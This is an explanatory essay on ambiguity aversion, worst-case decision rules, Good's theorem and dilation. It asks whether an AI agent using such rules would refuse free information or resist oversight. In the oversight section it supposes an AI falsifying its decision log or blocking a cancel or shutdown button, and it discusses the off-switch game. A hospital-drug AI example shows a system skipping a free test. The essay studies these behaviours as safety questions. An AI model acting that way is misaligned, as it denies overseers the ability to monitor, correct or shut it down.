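# Would an ambiguity-averse AI refuse information or resist oversight?

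## Ambiguity, worst-case choice and the value of free information

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known chances over unknown ones, other things equal. Someone shows it if they would rather bet on a fair coin than on a coin of unknown bias, for the same prize and whichever side the bet is on. "Ambiguity" here means uncertainty in which the evidence does not fix a single probability. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of uncertainty from measurable risk in 1921, and in 1961 Daniel Ellsberg turned the distinction into a test using an urn and coloured balls.

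Some researchers want AI systems to act cautiously when the data are too thin for exact probabilities. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) cites proposals to use imprecise probabilities in AI, and work on ambiguity aversion for autonomous security systems. But in some decisions an ambiguity-averse agent will give up something of value to stay uninformed, and in others it will abandon a plan that it made for itself. If an AI can come to behave this way, its designers need to know whether it would also resist people who try to inform it, monitor it, correct it or switch it off. Neth concedes that nothing in the architecture of current language models obviously corresponds to such a decision rule, so the question concerns AI agents whose behaviour the rule would describe well.

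### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are black and the other sixty are red or yellow, but the bettor has no information about the proportion of red to yellow. One ball is drawn at random, and each of the four bets below pays 10 or nothing.

| Bet | Black (30 balls) | Red (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: on black | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| II: on red | 0 | 10 | 0 |
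| III: on black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| IV: on red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The bettor chooses between bets I and II and then, for the same urn, between III and IV. Ellsberg reported in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that people very often choose I and IV. In his urn, red was the colour with the known number; the labels here follow Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), which uses black instead. Each choice looks sensible by itself. Bet I has exactly a one-third chance of winning, while the chance for bet II could be anything from zero to two thirds. Bet IV has exactly a two-thirds chance, while the chance for bet III could be anything from one third to certainty.

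But no single set of probabilities fits both choices. If the bettor had one probability for each colour, choosing I over II would mean that P(black) is greater than P(red), and choosing IV over III would mean that P(red) + P(yellow) is greater than P(black) + P(yellow). Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides of the second inequality makes P(red) greater than P(black), which contradicts the first. Changing the size of the prize does not help, since the argument assumes only that winning is better than losing.

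This was awkward for the standard theory of rational choice, which the statistician Leonard Savage had published in 1954. In Savage's theory, a rational agent acts as if it had a single probability for every event and a utility for every outcome, and it picks the option with the highest expected utility, the average of the option's possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. One of the axioms, the sure-thing principle, requires that a choice between two options not depend on a payoff they share. Bets III and IV are the same as bets I and II, except that both pay 10 on yellow instead of nothing, so anyone who takes I over II should also take III over IV.

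Ellsberg tried such problems on some distinguished colleagues. Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms, or said they would. Jacob Marschak broke them cheerfully. Howard Raiffa tended to break them by intuition and then felt guilty about it. When Ellsberg last asked Savage, he also broke them and, on reflection, wanted to keep doing so. These were conversations, and controlled experiments came later. *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* cites Camerer and Weber's 1992 survey of those experiments for the finding that people do depart from the theory.

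Ellsberg thought such people were responding to the quality of their information about the likelihoods, which he treated as a third consideration beside the payoffs and the likelihoods. That quality depends on how much evidence there is, how reliable it is and whether it all points the same way, so a large body of conflicting evidence can leave a matter highly ambiguous. His examples of ambiguous matters were the results of research and development, the performance of a new president and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent.

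Al-Najjar and Weinstein think these choices are a mistake. In ordinary life the other side of a bet can often rig the odds, so avoiding unknown odds is a good habit, and people carry it over to an urn that nobody is rigging. Their more serious objection is about what happens when someone chooses more than once and can learn something in between. That objection matters more for AI than the psychology does, because a designer can decide whether to copy the habit.

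### Choosing by the worst plausible probability

The bettor at the urn is not wholly ignorant. A third of the balls are black, so every plausible assignment of probabilities to black, red and yellow has the form (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ), with λ somewhere between 0 and 2/3. All the probability functions that an agent treats as plausible make up its set of probabilities, or credal set. The best-known rule for choosing with such a set comes from the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 1989. Work out the expected utility of an option under every probability in the set, keep the lowest figure, and pick the option whose lowest figure is highest. With C for the set, f for an option, u for utility and Eₚ for the average under the probability p, the agent picks the option that attains

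max over f of ( min over p in C of Eₚ[u(f)] ).

The rule is called maxmin expected utility, or often gamma-maximin among philosophers. If C contains just one probability, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility. For the urn, with a win worth 10 units of utility, it gives these figures.

| Bet | Expected utility for a given λ | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: on black | 10 × 1/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
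| II: on red | 10 × λ | 0 | 6.67 |
| III: on black or yellow | 10 × (1 − λ) | 3.33 | 10 |
| IV: on red or yellow | 10 × 2/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

The agent compares 3.33 with 0 and takes I over II. It compares 3.33 with 6.67 and takes IV over III. These are Ellsberg's choices. No single probability of drawing red is consistent with both, but the agent can make both because it evaluates bet II as if the urn held no red balls and bet III as if all sixty were red.

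A maxmin agent evaluates each bet using the worst *probability* in its set, then averages over the outcomes in the usual way. This is less pessimistic than considering only the worst possible outcome. An agent that did that would be indifferent between the bets, since each can pay nothing, which is why Ellsberg rejected that rule as an explanation of people's choices. The wider a maxmin agent's set of probabilities, the more cautious it is. If it had grounds to rule out every urn with fewer than 31 red balls, the lowest expected value of bet II would rise to 3.44 and it would bet on red.

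Gilboa and Schmeidler, who proposed the formula, proved that an agent chooses by it exactly when its preferences meet a short list of conditions. The choices then determine the set C uniquely, provided C is closed and convex and the agent is not indifferent between all options. Most of the conditions are standard. The distinctive one is "uncertainty aversion": an agent that is indifferent between two options must like a mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, a bet on red and a bet on yellow each have a lowest expected utility of 0. A ticket that pays on red or on yellow according to a fair coin flipped after the draw removes the ambiguity, because it wins with a chance of one third however the sixty balls divide. Its expected utility is therefore 3.33. The usual independence axiom rules out any such gain from mixing. Gilboa and Schmeidler replace it with a weaker condition,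 "certainty-independence", under which mixing two options with the same *sure* prize, in the same proportion, must not change which of them the agent prefers.

An agent with a set of probabilities also needs a way to learn. The usual method is prior-by-prior updating, which means conditioning every probability in the set on the evidence and keeping all the results. As Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, define it, the new set for a hypothesis H after evidence E is

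{ p(H given E) : p in C, p(E) not zero }.

Suppose an agent treats two probabilities of rain as plausible, 20% and 40%, and is sure that its barometer falls before 90% of wet days and 10% of dry days. When the barometer falls, the agent conditions both probabilities on that evidence, and its new set is 69% and 86%. The evidence has raised the range and narrowed it slightly. Some evidence widens the range whatever the result, an effect called dilation, which causes most of the trouble with free information.

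### Good's theorem

An agent with a single probability distribution that maximises expected utility has no reason to refuse free information, meaning evidence it can get without giving anything up or changing its options and their payoffs. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that such an agent never loses, in expectation, by taking free information before it chooses.

Good was answering a puzzle posed by the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything the bettor knows. If both are correct relative to their evidence, why should the bettor use the second? Good replied that the bettor can expect to do better that way. The idea was older than Good's 1967 note. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a version in a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson,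 and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had left another in an unpublished manuscript. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, thinks the definition behind the theorem was a more important contribution than the theorem itself. These writers defined the value of information exactly, as how much better an agent expects to do, by its own rule, if it learns before choosing.

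The definition works as follows. Say that an observation has several possible results, exactly one of which will occur. An agent that chooses now gets the expected utility of the option that looks best now. An agent that observes first will wait for the result E and then take whichever option is best given E. Beforehand it does not know which result will come, so it values observing at the average of those later best figures, each weighted by the probability of the result. Good's theorem is the inequality

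sum over E of p(E) × ( max over f of E[u(f) given E] )  ≥  max over f of E[u(f)].

The proof uses a table with a row for each option and a column for each possible result. Each cell holds the expected utility of that option given that result. Choosing now means committing to a single row, so its value is the highest row average. Observing first means taking the best cell in every column, so its value is the average of those best cells. Since no cell is higher than the best cell in its own column, no row average can be higher than the average of the column bests. The two values are equal only if some single row is best in every column that has a chance of coming up, in which case the information could make no difference to a sensible choice. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the observing agent to a government that may set a different tax regime in each American state. By its own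 measure, that government can do no worse than one that has to impose the same regime on all fifty.

Bradley and Steele give a numerical example. Urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y holds ten white ones. A fair coin picks the urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The agent can decline to bet and get 0, or bet on black, which gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Without further information, the bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, so the agent bets. Suppose the agent can first learn which urn the coin picked. It then bets if the urn is X, gaining 3, and declines if the urn is Y, getting 0. The average is 1.5, so the information is worth 0.5.

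They then make the urns less extreme, with eight black and two white marbles in X and the reverse in Y. Betting is now worth 2.2 if the urn is X and −0.2 if it is Y, so the informed agent still declines on Y. It expects 1.1 if it learns which urn it has before choosing, compared with 1 if it doesn't. With a split of seven and three, the bet is worth 0.2 even if the urn is Y, so the agent would bet whatever it learned, and the information is worth exactly zero. The value of the information never falls below zero, but the theorem concerns what the agent expects before it looks. The agent can still be unlucky. In the original example, it may learn that the urn is Y and be left with nothing, when a moment before it had a bet worth 1.

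### What the theorem assumes

The proof is valid, so an agent that does better by its own standards without free information must violate one of the assumptions. Skyrms explicitly stated several of them in *The Value of Knowledge*.

The agent has to maximise expected utility with a single probability function. In the table, that function gives each column a fixed weight, the same for every row. A maxmin agent has no fixed weights, because the worst probability for one option may not be the worst for another. Ahmed and Salow record that Good himself raised the worry about imprecise probabilities in 1974 and credited it to Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld.

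The agent also has to be certain that it will condition on what it learns and then choose the best option. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who has no reason to want an experiment, because he expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. Neth argues that the assumption of certainty is doubtful for AI, because exact conditioning is computationally intractable in general and an advanced system might reasonably doubt its own updating. For any chance of failure, however small, there is some decision in which maximising expected utility means refusing free information. An AI with no ambiguity aversion could therefore still turn information down, though Neth's argument does not establish how often it would face such a decision.

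The observation must also not change the world or the available options. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed. He is sure it is dry because he lit it earlier, but having been lit, it can't be used again.

The observation must also be free, which for Ahmed and Salow means that it takes no money or time and involves no lost opportunities. Bradley and Steele add that information isn't free if knowing it spoils something, as when someone learns the ending of a novel or the details of their own surprise party.

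Some subtler conditions can fail even for agents with precise probabilities. One is that the possible results must not overlap. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with sixty unmarked positions and an observer who can judge the hand only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and two of those three are even. The evidence always favours the wrong answer about whether the number is odd or even. If offered bets on odd and even that cost 60 cents and pay a dollar, the observer will buy the losing one after looking, and so does better not to look. Skyrms notes another failure in evidential decision theory, which values an act partly by what the act is a sign of. An AI that refuses free information is therefore not necessarily ambiguity-averse, and attributing the refusal to ambiguity aversion requires showing that the other assumptions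 held.

### Ambiguity aversion is not risk aversion

In economics, a risk-averse agent is usually one whose utility for money is concave, so that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Such an agent prefers a sure $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, although both pay $50 on average. But it still maximises expected utility, and Good's theorem applies to it because the proof does not depend on how utility relates to money.

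The two-urn example shows this. Suppose the agent has a wealth of 1 and its utility is the square root of its wealth. Betting on black with no information then has an expected utility of 0.5 × √4 + 0.5 × √0 = 1, the same as declining, so the agent is now indifferent. If it learns the urn first, its utility is √4 = 2 when the urn is X and √1 = 1 when the urn is Y, an average of 1.5, so it still wants to know. Concave utility cannot explain Ellsberg's choices either, because his bets have only two payoffs and the contradiction appears whatever utilities the agent gives them.

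A different kind of sensitivity to risk does depart from expected utility theory. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a theory in which an agent may give extra weight to an option's worst outcomes even when it knows all the chances. Neth points out that such agents sometimes avoid information, because they give extra weight to the risk that the evidence will mislead them. So Good's theorem covers a "risk-averse AI" if the aversion is in its utility function, but not if it is in its decision rule.

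### Three things that go by the name of oversight

Suppose an AI system orders drugs for a hospital. The AI can get information by checking the stockroom before it places an order. Pharmacists can get information about the AI by reading a log of how it reached the order. They can also overrule the AI by cancelling the order or shutting the system down. People use the word "oversight" for any of these, and an agent may welcome one and resist another.

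Good's theorem applies directly only to the stockroom check, because it concerns a single agent's probabilities and that same agent's later choice. When the pharmacists read the log, the AI may learn nothing, but the pharmacists may act on what they read and change the AI's options or payoffs, which the theorem holds fixed. A cancel button gives someone else the final decision. An expected-utility maximiser that always wants to check the stockroom could therefore still have reasons to falsify its log or block the button, and an ambiguity-averse system that would rather not check might have no objection to the pharmacists reading the log or using the button. Wanting information and accepting oversight are connected when a cancelled order is itself evidence of what the pharmacists want. The off-switch game, a model of an AI that can propose an action and let a human approve it or switch the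 AI off, relies on that possibility, though Neth warns that even there an AI can value learning and still not defer.

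## How learning can widen a set of probabilities and make information unwelcome

Good's theorem covers an agent with one probability function. Bradley and Steele show what can happen with a set of them by changing their two-urn example so that the agent no longer knows how the colours divide between the urns. There are still ten black and ten white marbles, ten marbles to an urn, and a fair coin still picks urn X or urn Y. Urn X may hold any number of black marbles from zero to ten, and urn Y holds the rest. The bet on black still gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white, and declining still gives 0.

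### A bet worth 1 until the agent learns the urn

Let q be the share of black marbles in X, so that the share in Y is 1 − q. Before anyone names the urn, the chance of drawing black is

½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½.

The unknown q cancels out, so every probability in the agent's set gives black exactly one half. The bet is still worth 1 under all of them, so a maxmin agent takes it.

Now suppose the agent learns that the coin picked X. The chance of black is now q, and the bet is worth 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1. Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, this value could be anywhere from −1 to 3. The maxmin agent judges the bet by its lowest possible value, −1, and declines. If it learns instead that the coin picked Y, the bet is worth 3 − 4q, which has the same range, so the agent declines again.

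| What the agent has learned | Chance of black | Expected value of the bet | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1 | Bet |
| The urn is X | 0 to 1 | −1 to 3 | Decline |
| The urn is Y | 0 to 1 | −1 to 3 | Decline |

An agent that can predict its own choices will foresee this. If it learns the urn, it will end up with 0 either way. If it pays a fee δ not to learn, it will bet and expect 1 − δ. So it will pay any fee below 1 to stay uninformed.

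Once the agent knows the urn, its own rule favours declining the bet, and it has no way to commit itself beforehand to betting. Given how it will choose, paying the fee to avoid learning the urn is a good decision, because the bet is worth 1 however the marbles are divided and declining is worth 0. Bradley and Steele acknowledge the appeal of learning the urn and betting anyway, since a sensible person would ignore useless evidence rather than pay to avoid it.

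It is also odd that no single probability in the set gives the agent a reason to refuse the information. By Good's theorem, the information has an expected value of at least zero under any fixed q, provided the agent will later act on that same q. But the maxmin agent acts as if X held no black marbles when it hears "X", and as if Y held none when it hears "Y". These suppositions can't both be true, because X and Y hold ten black marbles between them.

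### The lost hedge

Another way to describe the loss is as a hedge that the information breaks. Before the agent learns the urn, the bet on black amounts to half a bet on X and half a bet on Y:

½ × (4q − 1) + ½ × (3 − 4q) = 1.

Every black marble missing from X is in Y, so the two unknown chances cancel out as long as the agent doesn't know which urn the bet uses. Learning which urn it is makes the bet depend on that urn's unknown contents alone. The agent has ruled out the other urn, and the contents of both are unchanged, but the bet has become ambiguous.

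The same structure can arise in medicine. Suppose an AI that orders drugs for a hospital knows that a drug works in half of all patients and that half of all patients carry a certain gene, but has no data on whether the drug works better with the gene or without it. If the payoffs are like those of the marble bet, a maxmin system will order the drug for an untested patient but not for a tested one, whatever the test shows, so it has a reason to skip the test even if it is free. This reluctance applies only to information that the system would *receive*.

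### Dilation

The probability of black in this example dilates. For an exact definition, write P_low(H) and P_up(H) for the lowest and highest probabilities that the set gives to a hypothesis H, and let an observation have several possible results E, exactly one of which will occur. The observation strictly dilates H if

highest P_low(H given E) < P_low(H) ≤ P_up(H) < lowest P_up(H given E),

where "highest" and "lowest" range over the possible results. In words, the new range extends beyond the old one at both ends, whichever result the agent gets. For the urns, the inequality reads 0 < ½ ≤ ½ < 1. A range that widens after a surprising result and narrows after the others does not count, since there the agent may learn something. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, describe dilation as a uniform loss of precision, and they note the conflict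 with Good's theorem.

The year before, Seidenfeld and Wasserman had proved that if an observation dilates H under prior-by-prior updating, the set must contain a probability under which H and the observation are independent. To see why, suppose hearing "X" made black more likely under every probability in the set. Then hearing "X" would raise the lowest probability of black along with all the others, and the range could not extend downwards. For dilation, the agent must be unable to tell whether the evidence counts for the hypothesis or against it. If the set contains probabilities of both kinds and everything between them, it also contains one under which the evidence is irrelevant. In the urn example, this is the probability for five black marbles in each.

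This suggests that finding out the direction of the connection would partly solve the problem. If the hospital system knew only that the gene never makes the drug less effective, a positive test could no longer lower its estimate. But more ordinary data may not be enough. Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman showed in *Divisive conditioning* (1997) that in certain statistical models with sets of probabilities, dilation occurs even as the sample grows without limit.

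### When ignoring an observation is better than using it

Suppose a doctor who has to decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but the doctor has no idea which ones or by how much. Grünwald and Halpern think many doctors would disregard the address, and they prove in *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014, first presented in 2004) that this can be the best policy by the worst-case standard.

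In their general setting, the agent knows the probability of each value of Y (the disease) but nothing about how Y depends on an observation X (the address). Its set therefore contains every joint distribution of X and Y that agrees with the known probabilities of Y. No decision rule, however it randomises or responds to X, has a lower worst-case expected loss than ignoring X and always taking the action that is best given the known probabilities of Y. This is because ignoring X gives the same expected loss under every distribution in the set, and no other rule can do better under the distribution in which X is irrelevant to Y.

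Suppose that 10% of such patients have tuberculosis and that each wrong diagnosis counts as a loss of 1. A doctor who ignores the address always diagnoses flu and has an expected loss of 0.1. A doctor who updates prior by prior finds that, after learning any address, the probability of tuberculosis ranges from 0 to 1. Tossing a coin between the two diagnoses then has the best worst case, with an expected loss of 0.5. In general, if the known probability of tuberculosis is p, ignoring the address gives an expected loss of min(p, 1 − p), while tossing a coin gives 0.5. The coin toss is therefore worse whatever the true connection between address and disease, unless p is 0.5.

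The result needs strong assumptions. The loss must not depend on the observation, the agent must have no probabilities over the members of its set, and the set must include every possible connection between X and Y. If the agent partly knows the connection, ignoring X may or may not be best, and if it fully knows the connection, ignoring X generally isn't best. The result also depends on judging rules by their worst case. Grünwald and Halpern describe an agent that starts with a convenient uniform prior and has seen four past cases. If the observation is irrelevant, the agent's expected loss in one example is about 14% higher than if it had ignored the observation. If the observation reveals the answer, the agent predicts correctly, while an agent that ignores it is wrong half the time. Someone who cares about missed opportunities may prefer to accept the small loss in the first situation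 to avoid the large one in the second.

Ignoring an observation is also different from refusing to receive it. Grünwald and Halpern distinguish an agent that applies the worst-case test to whole policies, such as "diagnose flu whatever the address", from one that waits for the address before applying the test. Only the agent that waits would pay to avoid learning the address. They credit this point to Teddy Seidenfeld, who took it as evidence against applying the worst-case test after the observation. They agree that waiting is the poorer strategy, but they consider it reasonable either to ignore the observation or to choose a whole policy in advance.

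### Other ways to update

Perhaps prior-by-prior updating causes the dilation. Gong and Meng (2017) compare it with two alternatives in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* and find that the same set of probabilities can dilate under one rule and behave quite differently under another.

All three rules use ratios of the form P(H and E) / P(E). Prior-by-prior updating, also called the generalised Bayes rule, takes the lowest and highest values of this ratio across the set. Dempster's rule finds the new upper probability by dividing the highest value of P(H and E) by the highest value of P(E), even if these come from different members of the set. The Geometric rule finds the new lower probability by dividing the lowest value of P(H and E) by the lowest value of P(E). Dempster's rule and the Geometric rule each find the other limit by applying the same method to the negation of H and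 subtracting the result from 1.

They try the rules on an old puzzle. Three prisoners await execution, and one of them, chosen at random, will be paroled. One prisoner asks the guard to name one of the other two, B or C, who will die, and the guard answers truthfully. If the asker is the one to be paroled, the guard can name either, and nobody knows how he would choose. Let δ be the chance that he then says "B". Before the guard answers, the asker's chance of living is known to be 1/3. After "B", it is δ/(1 + δ), which could be anything from 0 to 1/2. The range is the same after "C", so either answer dilates the asker's chance.

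Their other example is an invented election poll in which some respondents leave questions blank, so the poll shows only that a voter's chance of supporting Clinton is between 30% and 70%. The table shows the result of each rule whichever prisoner the guard names and whichever party affiliation the voter reveals.

| Updating rule | Asker lives (before: 1/3) | Voter supports Clinton (before: 30% to 70%) |
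|---|---|---|
| Prior-by-prior | 0 to 1/2 | 17% to 83% |
| Dempster's | 1/2 | 29% to 71% |
| Geometric | 0 | 33% to 67% |

In the prisoner example, the alternatives avoid dilation but have serious drawbacks. Under Dempster's rule, the asker's chance of living rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever the guard says. Someone who updates this way will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Before the guard speaks, they would pay 65 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the asker dies. Afterwards, they would pay 45 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the asker lives. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they lose 10 cents either way. The Geometric rule has the reverse fault, because the asker's chance of living falls to zero whatever the guard says.

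Gong and Meng prove that prior-by-prior updating can never produce such a sure loss, but its ranges are always at least as wide as those of the other rules, which makes it the most prone to dilation. Switching between Dempster's rule and the Geometric rule doesn't get rid of the problem in general either. For a broad class of sets, if an observation with two possible results dilates a hypothesis under one of these rules, it must *narrow* the range under the other, whatever the result. They find this just as strange, because if every possible result would rule out the same probabilities, it is unclear why the agent didn't rule them out before looking.

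The choice of rule makes no difference for the two urns. The rules can disagree only when the probability of the evidence is imprecise, and each urn has a chance of exactly one half, so all three rules give a range of 0 to 1. A designer who wanted an AI to keep betting in this case would have to change something other than the rule.

Gong and Meng also ask how much dilation matters. If the range is an estimate of some true probability, a guarantee that new data will widen it is perverse. If the range represents the prices at which an agent is willing to bet, they are less concerned, because a wider range only keeps the agent out of some bets. But the agent can lose a lot by staying out, as in the two-urn case, where it gives up a bet that was worth 1 under every probability it considered.

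### Do people avoid information that breaks a hedge?

In *A Test of Information Aversion*, Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020) used an urn of this kind in an experiment with 115 people at a Heidelberg University laboratory in late 2019. The urn held 21 balls. Five were green and numbered 1, and five were blue and numbered 2. The other eleven were either green and numbered 3 or blue and numbered 4, in unknown proportions.

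Participants first chose between two bets. One paid €10 if the ball had a 1 or a 2, the other paid €10 if it had a 3 or a 4, and both paid €4 otherwise. The chances of winning were known, 10/21 and 11/21 respectively, because the unknown split between 3s and 4s affected neither bet. Participants then faced the same choice with a second urn of the same description, but the experimenters had already drawn the ball and announced its colour, and every payoff was €0.50 higher. If the ball was green, it had to be a 1 or a 3, so the unknown split now affected both bets. The chance of winning was anywhere from 5/16 to 1 on the low numbers and from 0 to 11/16 on the high numbers.

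Finally, participants chose which of their two selected bets they would rather have. Anyone who maximises expected utility should take the informed bet, since the information can't make them worse off and the bet comes with a bonus. But 61.7% of the participants preferred the uninformed bet.

The maxmin rule can explain this if the agent's set of probabilities is wide enough. Someone who thought the urn held between four and seven balls numbered 3 would need a bonus of at least €0.48 to accept the informed bet, so €0.50 would be just enough. Someone who thought every composition was possible would need about €1.27.

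Two further choices, modelled on Ellsberg's, identified the ambiguity-averse participants. They made up 42.3% of the people who preferred the uninformed bet and 20.5% of those who preferred the informed one, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.012). Among the ambiguity-averse, 76.9% gave up the bonus. They were also more likely than the others to switch between the low-number and high-number bets after learning the colour (51.3% against 27.6%).

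These figures support the theory but leave much unexplained. The percentages imply that more than half of the ambiguity-neutral participants (37 of 68) also gave up the bonus, and ambiguity aversion can't explain their choice. The experiment also doesn't directly show anyone refusing information, because everyone had heard the colour before choosing and could only turn down a bet made with that knowledge. Kops and Pasichnichenko infer that people would avoid the announcement itself, assuming they would have felt the same way about the other colour.

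Some participants may have found the informed bet harder to think about, or may have distrusted the announcement. *Testing Negative Value of Information and Ambiguity Aversion* (Pasichnichenko and Kops, *Journal of Economic Theory*, October 2023), the later version of the paper, reports that neither a wish to avoid complexity nor information of ambiguous reliability can reproduce the results. The correlation with ambiguity aversion remains, as does the conclusion that information can have negative value when it makes hedging impossible.

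### Information of uncertain reliability

In the urn examples, the agent can trust what it hears, but in practice an agent often has only a rough idea of how reliable a source is, as when an investor hires a consultant with a short track record. *Value of Partial Information* (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025) analyses such cases with a milder rule than maxmin. The agent uses any probability that the evidence fixes. If the evidence only narrows the truth to a group of possibilities, the agent treats them as equally likely and then lowers the result according to its aversion to ambiguity.

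In their example, a win is worth 1 and the agent has to guess which of two urns is in front of it. Urn I holds six green balls, three blue and one of unknown colour. Urn II holds two green, five blue and three unknown. Without further information, a guess is worth 1/2. The agent then sees the colour of one ball drawn from the urn. If the ball is green, a version of the generalised Bayes rule assigns 6/11 to Urn I and 2/9 to Urn II, and leaves 23/99 uncommitted. If the agent is moderately ambiguity-averse, so that it values complete ambiguity between winning and losing at 1/4, its best guess is now worth about 3/5. Seeing the ball is therefore worth about 1/10, even though the agent doesn't know exactly how well colour indicates the urn.

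The benefit can disappear if the agent knows less. If we add ten balls and the agent knows neither their colour nor which urn they are in, a sufficiently averse agent will reject the draw. At the pessimistic extreme, where the agent gives no credit for uncommitted probability, a guess is worth 1/3 without the draw and roughly 0.27 with it. So whether an ambiguity-averse agent welcomes unreliable information depends on how much probability is left uncommitted after the observation compared with before.

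Eichberger and Pasichnichenko also give a general test, modelled on a 1951 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. Blackwell showed that one experiment is more valuable than another to every expected-utility maximiser exactly when the other is a noisier version of it. In their test, a source counts as more informative than another only if averaging the beliefs it could lead to gives the beliefs that the other could lead to. They prove that, if the agent is neutral about ambiguity in the signals themselves, one source is more valuable than another in every decision problem exactly when it is more informative in this sense. Naming the urn in Bradley and Steele's example fails this test when compared with saying nothing. Whichever urn is named, the agent becomes completely uncertain about the colour, and no average of those two states of belief gives back the even chance it started with.

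### Information that removes ambiguity

An ambiguity-averse agent can also be more eager for information than an ambiguity-neutral one. Snow (2010), in *Ambiguity and the value of information*, showed that the more averse an agent is to ambiguity, the more it values information that removes ambiguity.

Suppose an urn holds either eight black marbles and two white or the reverse, and an agent wins 10 if it correctly names the colour of the next marble drawn. An agent that thinks the two compositions equally likely values its guess at 5. It would pay up to 3 to learn the composition first, because it could then name the more common colour and expect to win 8. A maxmin agent whose set of probabilities includes certainty in each composition, and which can't choose a colour by tossing a coin, values either guess at 2. It would also expect 8 after learning the composition, so it would pay up to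 6.

This case and the earlier one differ in which unknown the information resolves. Bradley and Steele's agent pays not to hear which urn the coin toss selected, because it still wouldn't know how the marbles were divided. If it learned the division first, it would have precise probabilities and no objection to hearing the name of the urn. It would also accept both facts together, because its expected value would then be between 1 and 1.5, depending on the division, which is at least as good as betting without either fact. For the hospital system, the equivalent would be trial data on how well the drug works with and without the gene. With those data, it would no longer have this reason to avoid the test.

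## Why a plan made before the evidence is dropped after it

In the two-urn example, an agent wants to bet on black but declines once it learns which urn the coin picked. Al-Najjar and Weinstein produce the same kind of reversal with Ellsberg's urn, without dilation. A short argument shows that any agent that makes Ellsberg's choices faces the same conflict, whether or not it uses the maxmin rule.

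### Ellsberg's urn in two steps

The urn again holds 30 black balls and 60 red or yellow ones. The agent must choose between bet III, which pays 10 on black or yellow, and bet IV, which pays 10 on red or yellow. It can choose right away or wait until someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If the ball is yellow, the agent collects 10 with either bet. If it isn't, the agent picks black or red.

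A maxmin agent that could commit in advance would choose bet IV, which guarantees 20/3, while bet III guarantees 10/3. The announcement makes no difference to this plan, because waiting and then picking red pays the same as bet IV whatever the colour of the ball.

Now suppose the agent waits and hears that the ball is not yellow. It conditions each of its probability distributions (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ) on that evidence. The chance of black becomes (1/3) / (1/3 + λ), which ranges from 1/3 to 1. The chance of red becomes λ / (1/3 + λ), which ranges from 0 to 2/3.

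| When the agent chooses | Guaranteed by black (bet III) | Guaranteed by red (bet IV) | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 10/3 | 20/3 | Red |
| After hearing "not yellow" | 10/3 | 0 | Black |

So the agent switches to black. If it practises sophisticated choice, it predicts its own later choices and takes them into account now, so it will foresee this switch. Waiting will leave it with the equivalent of bet III, worth 10/3, while choosing now gives it bet IV, worth 20/3, so it will pay any fee below 10/3 to avoid the announcement.

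An agent that fails to predict the switch can do even worse. Suppose it can either take bet III for free or pay 1 to hear the announcement and then choose. It pays, because it intends to pick red and values that plan at 20/3 − 1. If the ball isn't yellow, it switches to black. It then has bet III minus the fee, which leaves it 1 worse off than if it had taken bet III at the start, whatever the colour of the ball. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this naive behaviour irrational, and their main critic agrees, so the dispute is about agents that foresee the switch.

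As with the two urns, the agent has lost a hedge, because once yellow is ruled out, the bet on red depends on λ alone. But here no event dilates. The chance of red ranges from 0 to 2/3 both before the announcement and after "not yellow", and "yellow" settles both bets. A designer who protected an AI only from dilating evidence would miss this case.

Again, the agent would not switch under any single probability in the set. It switches because it judges the bet on black or yellow before the evidence as if the urn held no yellow balls, and the bet on red after the evidence as if the urn held no red balls.

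### Two principles that an Ellsberg chooser cannot both keep

The switch violates dynamic consistency, which means still wanting, after the evidence arrives, to carry out the plan that was best beforehand. The agent could keep its plan by violating a different principle, which decision theorists call consequentialism. In decision trees, this means choosing at each point only by what can still happen, not by past options or plans. (It has little to do with the ethical theory of the same name.)

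Each principle seems reasonable, but together they rule out Ellsberg's choices. Bet I pays on black and bet II on red, and bets III and IV add a payment on yellow to each. If one agent has to choose between I and II, another with the same attitudes has to choose between III and IV, and both learn that the ball is not yellow, they face the same choice between black and red for a prize of 10. Consequentialism requires them to choose the same color. If they pick black, dynamic consistency requires that they preferred I to II and III to IV beforehand. If they pick red, they must have preferred II to I and IV to III. Neither case allows Ellsberg's pattern of choosing I and IV.

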